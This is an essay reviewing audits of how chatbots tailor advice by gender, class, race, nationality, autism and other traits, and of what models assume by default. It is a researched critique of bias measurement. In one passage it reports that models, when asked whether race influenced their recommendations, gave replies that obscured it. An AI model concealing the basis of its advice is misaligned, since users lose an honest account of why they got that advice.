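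In the answers, the suggested request averaged $2,408 more for men than for women of the same age in the same occupation. Pensions and health insurance came up about equally often for both, but less standard terms did not. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave, while answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options.

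These percentages are shares of all mentions, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of women got advice about childcare. If childcare came up in four of every hundred answers to women and one of every hundred answers to men, answers to women would still contain 80% of the mentions.

For the second study, Born and her co-authors preregistered their predictions and put 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. This time the candidates did not state their gender, and the only cues to it were a first name and matching pronouns. All the names were stereotypically white. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 terms from the first study by importance.

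All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and it averaged $5,820. Born and colleagues advise against relying on that average because the models differ so much. Since each model answered the same number of queries, Claude must account for about two-thirds of the average gap. The other three would average roughly $2,450, close to the gap in the first study. The models also gave men wider salary ranges, which leaves them more room to bargain.

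The rankings differed too. The table gives odds ratios for some of the largest differences. Its last column shows what each ratio would mean if the term ranked in the top half of the list for 50% of men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio, women against men | Share of women with the term in the top half, if it is 50% for men |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
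| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Relocation assistance would matter a good deal to the 34-year-old whose promotion is in another city, but a woman in that position would be less likely to find it near the top of her list. The advice can narrow men's choices too. A father who wants six months at home with a baby is less likely to learn from these models that he could negotiate for it.

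Of the 25 terms, 24 showed a statistically significant difference, but with 80,000 queries even tiny differences reach significance. The researchers call many of the effects modest. In the first study, answers to women contained 68% of the mentions of mental health and wellness support, but in the second, wellness programmes were the only term without a significant difference.

The two designs relate to different ways an answer could influence someone. In the free-text study, an answer could omit a term, and the user might never think of it. In the ranking study, every list contained all 25 terms, so only their order could matter, as the order of people's own thoughts did in the light-bulb experiments.

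To find out whether the pattern followed traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the less importance the models gave it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was −0.71, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. With only 25 terms, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.86 to −0.45, but even −0.45 would be a clear relationship, and the pattern appeared in all four models. The audit doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the training text, fine-tuning or the instructions that companies give their models.

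### Whether the models only predict what people want

Born and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the models may have learned a real difference between men and women. Women may on average care more about flexible work and men more about pay, and an adviser who knows nothing else about a client might reasonably start from the average.

Real differences in what women and men want are a poor explanation for the gaps in salary advice. Wanting flexible hours isn't the same as wanting less money, and nothing in the questions suggested that the candidate would accept lower pay for flexibility. If all four models had learned the same real difference, one model's gap should not be ten times another's. A model might instead be predicting what women usually earn, but advising a woman to aim for that amount would pass an existing pay gap on to her.

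The objection is more plausible for the other terms, and the audit can't settle it. The 500 raters said which terms they associated with caregivers, not which terms they would want for themselves. To test the models' accuracy, researchers would have to ask managers and consultants of these ages what they want from a job offer, then compare their answers with the rankings.

Born and her co-authors reply that accuracy would not excuse the models. Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for judging a person by their group's average when information about the person is missing, even if the average is correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men care more about flexibility than about pay. An adviser who puts flexibility first for all women and pay first for all men suits 120 of every 200 people. An adviser who ignores gender and puts pay first for everyone suits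 100. Using the accurate stereotype therefore suits 20 more people but still gives 80 the wrong priority.

But taken strictly, this reply rules out too much. Age also defines a group, and few people would object if a chatbot brought up pensions more readily with a 60-year-old than with a 25-year-old. A better argument against the models is that they have an easy alternative. Employers fall back on group averages partly because they can't easily find out how productive an applicant will be. A chatbot can ask users whether flexibility or pay matters more to them and get an answer in seconds, or it can present both priorities to everyone.

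The second part of the reply is that people's preferences depend on their circumstances, including workplace norms and the care they expect to provide. A model that learns these preferences may help to preserve the conditions behind them. This argument comes close to the mistake Uma Narayan warned against, treating women's wishes as not their own, but there is some evidence for it. Born and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Amen Jalal, in which women and men differed less in their preference for family-friendly terms when the long-term loss of pay was obvious. If that finding is right, some of the average difference reflects what people know about the trade-off, and an adviser who takes the difference as given misses a chance to explain the trade-off.

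### Class, country and how much the model knows

The negotiation studies told the models very little about the candidates. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested whether the amount of information matters. They had six models play an experienced school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about invented American students. Each case described "a student" or a student with one of 14 labels, such as low-income, affluent, Asian female or first-generation. The descriptions ranged from the label alone to a full record of grades, attendance and activities. The questions covered ten kinds of decision, with three questions on each, and every case had ten versions. The researchers scored the resulting 243,000 answers from 1 to 4.

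Class made the most consistent difference. The graduation-planning questions covered the student's potential, chance of success and likely future, from a service-industry job to a professional career. Given only the label, with no information about school performance, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points below "a student" and affluent students 0.39 points above, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale. The gap in college counselling was nearly as large, with low-income students 0.42 points below and affluent students 0.47 above.

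Facts about the student reduced these differences. Across all groups, the average gap from the unlabelled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures, such as a grade average. For class labels, the gap fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since chance differences raise an average that ignores plus and minus signs.

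A model may fill gaps in a description with whatever it associates with the label, and it has fewer gaps to fill when it knows the grades. But DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average than unlabelled ones when it had their grades. The models blamed working-class and immigrant students' problems on lack of effort, rather than outside causes, more than they did an unlabelled student's when descriptions were vaguely positive, but less when descriptions gave average grades and attendance.

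In college counselling, the models rated Asian students higher than the unlabelled student, and Black female students 0.37 points higher, although teachers have tended to underestimate Black students. The models also expected more involvement from the parents of first-generation students. Most surprisingly, when the models had no grades and only a description such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", they rated students in nearly every labelled group higher than an unlabelled student described in the same words. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for stereotypes during training. In the same study, however, Hispanic male students got lower ratings for extracurricular activities, and immigrant students got lower ratings for gifted programmes when the models had only the label.

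The results also varied considerably between models. GPT-5.2 showed a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 groups, while Grok 4.1 Fast rated poor students lowest and affluent students highest. Each model in this audit answered as a counsellor judging a student. The results show how the models assessed low-income students, but a chatbot might word its advice differently when talking to the student directly.

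In *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), the invented students asked for themselves. Each was in the final year of a first degree and wanted three suggestions for a master's programme with a good chance of admission. The 360 profiles combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the suggestions were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. India has about 46 universities in the world ranking the researchers used, but Llama suggested only one of them and the other two models suggested none.

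The models suggested more prestigious universities to richer students. Mistral's suggestions had an average world rank of about 44 for a student from a "high-class" background and about 510 for an otherwise identical student from a "low-class" background, if unranked universities count as 1,200th. For Llama the averages were about 116 and 249. Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping", because the models filter out top universities that offer scholarships. The students had mentioned their finances, so some attention to cost was reasonable, but a helpful answer could have suggested both a cheaper university and a famous one with funding. Leaving out the funded option resembles the omission described earlier, in which a person never rejects an option because it never comes up.

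Even when the students said they had a strong record in engineering, the models still gave women and transgender students many suggestions in social policy. The three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

An audit from India is another reason to be cautious about the effect of information. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of thousands of fictional Indians. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. Mahajan did not supply these amounts, so the estimates were assumptions about the user. The table shows how much higher the estimated total was for men than for women after the advice.

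| What the profiles included besides gender | Gap between men's and women's averages | Gap between their medians |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, employment, town or country | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Education, employment and home district | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Age, education, employment, town or country, and caste | 49.4% | 15.4% |

Mahajan concludes that including the district in a profile sharply reduces the gender gap. The averages suggest this, but the medians, which a few very rich profiles can't distort, hardly changed. The profiles with districts also left out older people, who had the largest gap, so age rather than geography may explain the change in the averages. Including caste left the gender gap in the averages intact and added a caste gap, since the model assigned lower totals to people from disadvantaged castes.

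The advice also differed. A comparison by a second language model showed more about investing and starting a business in the answers for men, and more about cautious saving, community groups and working from home in those for women. A keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the answers differed more in emphasis than in subject.

Together, these results suggest that more information reduces bias when it replaces a guess the model was making from the label, as grades replace a guess about a student's ability. It helps less when the model also uses the label to judge something the information doesn't cover, such as which subjects suit a woman. In the promotion example, "I don't want children" would probably remove the remark about schools but might not change the salary target.

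### Advice for people who say they are autistic

Some people tell a chatbot about a diagnosis because they want different advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they mention autism. The researchers wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to go or politely decline. Six models then wrote variations, producing 120 scenarios per stereotype.

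Wohn and colleagues checked that their questions captured the stereotypes they were studying, which most audits assume. They first had the user claim the stereotypical trait ("I have poor social skills") or its opposite, without mentioning autism, and confirmed that this changed the advice in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype. They then compared users who said they were autistic with users who didn't mention autism. The study used 345,000 answers.

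Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. The advice changed most for invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline 74.4% of the time when they mentioned autism and 15.5% when they did not. On average across the six models, advice to decline became about 2.4 times as common. Most models also became more likely to advise against going on a date, trying something new or confronting someone. Mentioning autism made little difference in scenarios about low intelligence, honesty or meanness, so the models did not apply every stereotype they had learned.

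The models also did not always treat "autistic" as a synonym for the stereotypical trait. In the dating scenarios, the changes for autistic users did not closely match those for users who said they had no interest in romance. The models may have been responding to a more general assumption, such as that autistic people are fragile and should avoid stress.

There is no correct answer to whether a tired person should go for drinks, so the figures alone don't show that the advice was bad. Wohn and colleagues therefore interviewed 11 autistic adults and showed them some of the results. The participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One was furious at a reply that discouraged asking someone out and thought such advice could do real harm, while another said that in this scenario "it kind of makes sense". A third appreciated the caution because they did not want to be pushed into burnout.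 A fourth objected that the advice keeps a person safe but is "not helping you be you". Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

Several participants viewed the advice more favorably after reading a model's reasons for it. One expected condescension but found concern for the user's comfort. The pattern is harder to notice in everyday use because each reply comes with a sensible reason and the user never sees how often other people get the opposite advice.

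Most participants said they would still mention autism if they asked a chatbot for personal advice. This complicates the idea of discrimination, because a chatbot that ignored the diagnosis would be ignoring something the user chose to say. Wohn and colleagues conclude that a difference in advice isn't enough to establish bias, since some people can see personalisation where others see bias. The candidates in the negotiation audit had only given a name, and giving a name isn't a request for advice suited to women. But even a user who wants the diagnosis taken into account may not want it to determine the advice. A chatbot could ask whether parties tire them instead of assuming so and advising them to stay at home.

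### Guessing who is asking

Users who don't mention their gender, race or diagnosis may still face such assumptions, because models also pick up hints. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some, the user said nothing about who they were but talked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. The researchers then estimated what the model had inferred, partly with a *probe*, a simple program that learns to read a feature such as the user's race from the model's internal numbers.

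The models inferred identities from these hints, especially gender and race. In other conversations, the user stated an identity at the start and then brought up topics associated with a different group. For example, a user might say he is a man and then talk about designing clothes. All three models sometimes responded to such topics by treating users as a gender other than the one they had stated. So correcting a model once may not be enough if the rest of the conversation suggests a different identity.

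Hints about a user's race can also change recommendations. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, now outdated, to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. Some users stated their race, while others only mentioned something associated with it, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. Both groups were recommended places with more people of their own race, though hints had a smaller effect. Dialect alone had little effect. When a user asked whether race had influenced the list, the replies tended to obscure that it had.

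Even users who wanted their race taken into account could get a narrow selection. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were home to only 7.8% of those cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's recommendations covered more than half. A person who asks for places where they would feel at home may therefore see far fewer options than the city offers, and mentioning their race to get better recommendations can be what narrows them.

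### Earlier audits and conflicting results

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran the first large audit of real conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations, changing only the user's name, which the chatbot can store and use in later chats. Another language model compared the replies and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly. Stereotypes were most common when users asked for a story, appearing in more than 2% of pairs for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models.

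This doesn't necessarily contradict the negotiation audit, because the two measured different things. Most messages to a chatbot have little to do with gender, so an average over all of them will be low even if career advice is badly skewed. The OpenAI team also looked for stereotypes in individual pairs of replies. If a chatbot listed stock options sixth for a woman and third for a man, the difference would hardly stand out in a single pair and would only become visible in an average over thousands.

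Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after *reinforcement learning*, a stage of fine-tuning that rewards preferred replies. The stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. When asked what 44:4 is, an early version of GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" about a ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" about chromosomes. The finished model told both that the answer was 11. Developers can therefore remove much of the bias in a model, at least of the kinds they measure.

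Another audit, by Due, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT typical girls' and boys' names with ages from 10 to 16 and asked what each child could become. The share of careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics differed greatly between girls' and boys' names. ChatGPT also made fewer such suggestions in Danish, Catalan and Hindi than in English. ChatGPT has changed so much since then that these results describe an old model. Still, some of the people asking are at the age when, in Paris, a single visit from a scientist could influence what girls went on to study.

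Other early audits found different groups at a disadvantage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit with 42 kinds of question, in which names associated with Black women got the least favourable advice. Another audit, with 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, found that models favoured names that sounded white and female. Models can favour women in hiring and still suggest lower salary targets to women who ask for advice, because they may have had more training against bias in hiring.

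Some newer studies found no overall difference. *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) added the asker's gender to questions about jobs, education, money and health from forums such as Reddit. Women and men received about the same amount of information in each category. For most individual questions, one of them got a noticeably better answer, sometimes the woman and sometimes the man. These differences evened out across hundreds of questions, which doesn't help someone who asks only one. But a model's replies would vary even if the same man repeated a question, so the gaps are evidence of bias only where they exceed that variation. The study also mainly measured the amount of information, which can be equal in answers that suggest very different lives.

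Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. Neither the jobs nor the industries differed significantly by gender. GPT-5 suggested roles in human resources five times for women and once for men, but with 72 answers the study could detect only large differences. The adjectives did differ by gender, with words such as "empathetic" for women and "ambitious" for men. GPT-5 used 27 relational or emotional adjectives for women and 11 for men. The test for this difference treats every adjective as an independent observation, although each answer contained three, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

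The design of an audit can also create a gap where none exists. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gives an example from its own hiring experiment. In one part, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with white names 3.39, but the two sets of names had been assigned to different applications. In the main part, where every application appeared with every kind of name, both averages were 3.18. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking models to rank applications instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names.

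Audit results also depend on which cue signals the user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, chat history and explicit labels for the same group, over 14.8 million prompts. The cues had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, and the measured bias differed in size and even direction. "Emily" isn't interchangeable with "I am a woman", because a name also hints at race, age and class. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports that ten tests of ten recent models all detected bias but ranked the models differently, so Claude's large salary gap doesn't show that Claude is the most biased model in general.

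The negotiation results hold up fairly well against these criticisms. Their direction was the same whether gender was stated or signalled by a name, and in both free text and rankings. They are also consistent with the null results of Vohra and Ravikiran, where the models evaluated complete applications. The models in the negotiation study had very little information about the people they advised, and the school audit suggests that labels matter most in that situation.

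### What invented users leave out

The invented people in these audits state an identity and ask one question. Real users keep talking, and it's unclear what difference that makes. They may supply facts that replace the model's guesses, or mention hobbies that prompt new guesses. The gender study used real forum questions, but the researchers added the asker's gender by hand.

Several audits also made the model reply with a single letter, or pick either the party or the sofa, so it couldn't say that both were reasonable or ask a question back. Forced choices make small leanings visible, but they exaggerate how one-sided the advice would be in an ordinary chat. The first negotiation study is reassuring because its free-text answers showed the same leanings as its rankings.

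The results also date quickly. The autism and Indian audits both appeared in 2026 but tested older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Companies may have since reduced these biases or introduced others. Most personas were American, and most questions were in English. Born and her co-authors point out that people elsewhere may not associate the same terms with caregiving, and that a legal right to parental leave would change what there is to negotiate.

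None of the audits measured what users did with the advice. Decades of negotiation research suggest that people's prior expectations influence what they get, but a woman who reads a low target from a chatbot may already have a higher one from a colleague. The audits show that a model's assumptions about a user can change its advice, and that some answers mention options less often to one group than to another. That is only part of the evidence needed to show that the advice narrows users' sense of what is possible. Paired audits also miss whatever a model assumes about everyone.

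## Audits of what models assume when told nothing

Few audits both use prompts without personal details and compare the model's answers with an outside standard. Most only record what a model does by default, so they can't show how often the default is wrong.

### How a majority becomes a default

Suppose 70% of people of some age have a partner, and 1,000 people of that age ask a chatbot about a job in another city without mentioning their private lives. The chatbot could assume a partner in a random 70% of its replies, or it could make the most likely assumption every time, which is that the user has a partner.

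| How the model answers | Single users treated as having a partner | Partnered users treated as single | Users misaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Always the likeliest answer | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| "If you have a partner..." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always assumes a partner makes fewer mistakes than the proportional one, so a developer who only counted mistakes would prefer it. But all 300 of its mistakes fall on single users. The proportional model would give a single user who asked five such questions an 83% chance of at least one reply that fit their situation, while the model that always assumes a partner would give them no chance.

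How strongly a language model favors the most common assumption depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word according to its computed probability. At 0, it always picks the likeliest word, and settings in between make that word likelier than its computed probability. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 70% chance of mentioning a spouse, against 30% for not mentioning one, becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. This calculation is simplified, because real replies contain hundreds of words and an assumption can enter at any of them.

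A reply can also describe a life that most users don't lead, even if each of its assumptions is true of most users. If a reply makes four assumptions, each true of 70% of users and unrelated to the others, only 24% of users fit all four. In reality the share would be higher, because married people are more likely to have children, for instance, but it could still be less than half.

Training can have a similar effect to a low temperature. If 70% of the people who compare replies during fine-tuning prefer the one that mentions a spouse, a model that maximises its average rating will mention a spouse every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which training on a single measure of people's preferences could make the majority's preference almost totally dominant.

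### What later training adds

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety lost at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after every stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task, from summaries to stories, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished models kept 34% and 38% of the pretrained model's variety.

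Most of the loss of variety came from training on example answers. The version trained to reason before answering, which had learned from the outputs of two other models, lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The version trained on a wider mix of sources lost 38% there and another 23% during training on preference comparisons. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The choice of training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method.

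Some of the loss was an improvement, because part of the variety in mathematics and coding had consisted of wrong answers. A question such as whether to move for a promotion has no such wrong answers to remove. On a set of prompts about contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety. Its wording remained varied, so a user who asks again may get new sentences with much the same content.

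*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers per question from each version. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1% of the questions for the pretrained version and 28.5% for the fine-tuned one. The paper concludes that fine-tuning, not pretraining, causes the sameness.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) dispute that conclusion. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The fine-tuned model still favoured particular metaphors for most of these topics, and tended to compare time to a river. The examples had taught it only the form of a metaphor, so the river comparison must have come from pretraining.

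They then tried to change which comparisons the model favoured. When they added one example in which time was a sandwich, the model never used that comparison and still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 metaphors. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven copies of the example. One example of a comparison that the model already favoured raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Fortier and colleagues also made pretrained models converge through prompting alone. The variety that *The Alignment Tax* found in a pretrained model may therefore exist partly because nobody had prompted it to answer like an assistant.

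On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a preference the model already has. If the same holds for life advice, adding a few examples of unusual lives to the training data would do little, at least for lives the model finds very improbable. An unmarried 34-year-old is much less unusual than the sandwich metaphor, so the better comparison may be with metaphors the model already used occasionally. With one training example of the sixth most common of these, its share was only 1% to 12%.

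In a preliminary check in the metaphor study, how often a comparison appeared in the training text did not by itself predict which one the model would settle on. A model's default may therefore differ from the most common case in its training text, so researchers have to measure it instead of inferring it from the text or from census figures.

### Couples

The most lopsided default appeared in a small fiction experiment in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), where homogenization means a loss of variety across the answers that different people receive. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very brief, realistic love story about a nurse and collected 201 of them. Three other models judged the characters, rating 99% of the couples as heterosexual and none as same-sex. The nurse was a woman in about 73% of the stories, a man in under 2%, and of unclear gender in the rest.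 The temperature was 1, so a low setting cannot explain the result.

The absence of same-sex couples from the 201 stories is weaker evidence of underrepresentation than it seems. If 1% of couples were same-sex, a model that represented them proportionally would still have about a 13% chance of producing no such story. If the share were 3%, the chance would be 0.2%. The number of male nurses is stronger evidence, because Rios-Sialer compared it with data on the US nursing workforce and concluded that the model underrepresented an already small minority.

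In the same experiment, the default often held even when the prompt contradicted it. When Rios-Sialer made the story begin at the altar with "the nurse and his partner", about 20% of the couples were same-sex and 68% were heterosexual. In roughly one story in eight, the model made the nurse a woman, for example by introducing a man who was marrying her. When the opening was "the nurse and their partner", about 90% of the couples were heterosexual.

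A love story needs specific characters, and a single story about a female nurse and her husband harms nobody. The experiment used one prompt and one model, which is now old. It is relevant to advice because of how a model interprets the word "partner", which users often choose because it leaves gender open.

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were rewriting what people had written. The models turned 640 short texts into news reports or jokes. In one text, the writer was going to marry Kelsey and looked forward to calling her "my wife". The text didn't give the writer's gender, but in Gemini's joke, Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me". In another text, the writer was upset because Emma had broken up with them, and Gemini wrote "his partner, Emma". GPT-4o used "her" for Eli Thompson, who had cooked dinner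 for "the husband".

These examples don't show how often such errors occur, because they belong to a mixed group that made up 2.2% of the results and also included cases where a model mistook one person called "they" for several people. Kotek and colleagues did measure how the models gendered the main character of each text. When the text included "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it didn't, they often supplied a gender based on stereotype: "she" for a nurse, "he" for a doctor, and "he" more often than "she" where the noun suggested neither. Stating a fact thus protected people from assumptions much better than leaving it out, as in the school counselling audit.

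An older experiment found the same assumption in how models interpret conversations. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) gave three small models film dialogues and changed only the speakers' names. The models were less likely to recognise a couple when both speakers had names of the same gender. A chatbot that made this mistake might take a male user's boyfriend for a friend and give advice suited to a friendship.

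### Careers and study

The best-documented default in chatbots' career advice is a recent one, a bias toward AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 current models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, what to invest in or what kind of company to start. The 100 prompts, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", included no information about the person asking.

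Artificial intelligence appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually first when it did, with an average position of 1.23. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investment. Depending on the model, it appeared in 57% to 86% of lists.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody can say how often AI ought to appear. The wording of their prompts probably contributed to it. They cite other work in which asking for the "best" option "right now" made models recommend AI more often. Their instructions also demanded five items and no explanations, so a model could not ask what the user enjoyed or was good at. A list that starts with AI still has four other items, so its influence would come mainly from the order, as with the light bulbs, where people thought of more reasons for the option they considered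 first.

Two further experiments compared the models' estimates with real salaries. In the first, the models estimated pay for 2,004 real American jobs, half of them in AI and matched to the other half by occupation, state, industry and seniority. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In the second, Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the job titles within matched pairs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, while the real AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

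In the other experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates American college programmes had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates for AI programmes were about 28% higher than for similar computing programmes. A student who asks a chatbot to compare AI with database administration may therefore get an inflated idea of both the pay and the popularity of AI. This goes beyond listing AI as a default option, because a wrong salary also changes how attractive the option looks.

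Users who ask these questions in the same way get much the same list. A career adviser who recommends AI to everybody reaches a few dozen students at one school, but if most chatbots do so, the advice may become worse because so many people follow it and then compete for the same jobs. None of the three experiments tested whether anyone follows the advice.

### Growth before care

Models may also lean towards certain values. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, report that three models put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection when they advised on everyday dilemmas. If so, a chatbot would tend to favour the promotion over staying near an ailing parent, whoever asked. The finding deserves a close look, because it depends on several decisions about method:

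1. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, each already reduced to two options. More than half came from a forum for advice from women.
2. GPT-4o named the one value that best explained each option, in up to four words. This produced 2,288 different values.
3. Software and GPT-4o sorted these into four broad groups: growth, achievement, security and connection.
4. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one option per dilemma, with no explanation.
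5. The researchers counted how often each group of values won when it competed with another.

Connection won least often in all three models, and growth beat both security and connection. Growth was not significantly ahead of achievement in any model, so the two were effectively tied for first. The labels were fairly reliable, since two of the researchers checked 800 of them and both accepted 92%. Reversing the order of the options changed little, and about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same.

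The main gap is that the models' choices are not compared with those of people who read the same dilemmas, which would be needed to show that the models undervalue care. A value counts as favoured if the models choose it in more than half its contests, but wise friends, or Reddit's users, would not necessarily split their choices evenly. People tend to ask strangers about a friendship when it is going badly, so the option labelled "connection" may often be to keep seeing someone who treats the user badly. A good adviser would reject that option most of the time.

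Giving each option a single label also affects the results. One dilemma, similar to the 34-year-old's, is a choice between moving to a city and staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled these options "fulfillment" and "stability". If the user wanted to stay to be near family, "connection" would have been as good a label for staying, and choosing the city would have counted against care instead of security. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an option can express several values, and that forced choices may not carry over to ordinary replies.

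The remaining finding is that three models, tested with one method, consistently lean toward growth over security. The couples in the love stories are conventional, but this preference would encourage less conventional choices, such as leaving a steady job or a home town. Models can therefore assume a traditional family while favoring career change, and their advice could fit someone who wants a quiet life near their parents as poorly as someone who wants no children.

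### What the answers leave out

A model's default can also be to leave something out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention religion when people ask about grief, forgiveness, marriage or purpose. They coined the term *omissive bias* for a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. They asked 27 models 150 questions on these topics, and another model checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. On average, about 8% of answers contained such a reference.

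For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated whether they would expect an answer to such a question to refer to religion. Their ratings averaged around 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "maybe". Even respondents who were not religious gave moderate ratings.

The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which models and people disagreed most, so the benchmark would show a large gap even if the models had done reasonably well on the rest. The survey also asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they want from a chatbot. The paper is also inconsistent about when models mention religion. According to its summary, they do so more readily for abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, than for practical ones, such as grief, but one passage in its results reports the reverse.

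The scoring may have been too strict in places. One sample answer, to a user who regretted a year of mistakes, received the lowest score even though it suggested talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. The answer did include a spiritual option, but it was easy to miss in a list of four kinds of helper.

The benchmark is still useful because it measures omission directly. This is hard to do, since every answer leaves out nearly everything and researchers need a reason to say that a particular omission matters. Wingate and colleagues used ordinary people's expectations to decide, and others could do the same for options such as renting, staying single or moving back in with parents. A missing mention of prayer may matter little to a religious user, who will think of it anyway. It should matter more to someone who has drifted away from a religious community and might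 have gone back.

Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, asked six models what skills computing graduates need for a first job in each of ten African countries, from Egypt to Zambia. The models recommended much the same skills for every country, chiefly programming and artificial intelligence. The researchers checked each of the 60 answers for four signs of local knowledge: the local technology industry, language or culture, national policy, and local institutions. The answers contained 85 of a possible 240 signs (35%), and 15 answers had none.

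The result is more striking because the prompt specified the country, and the responses often didn't reflect it. A student in Lagos who doesn't mention Nigeria will presumably hear even less about it. The models varied widely. Llama 3 included 68% of the signs, with references to mobile money in Ghana and a national digital strategy in Tunisia, while Mistral's model included none. The models are two or more generations old.

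The count by Eze and colleagues supports the claim that the advice was generic, but not their stronger interpretation that it takes Western infrastructure and labour markets for granted. A beginner may need to know Python in Nairobi as much as in New York, so similar lists of skills are not necessarily wrong. The advice would do harm if it left out local routes, such as a job at a mobile money company, or depended on a fast, steady internet connection.

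### Having a child or leaving a job

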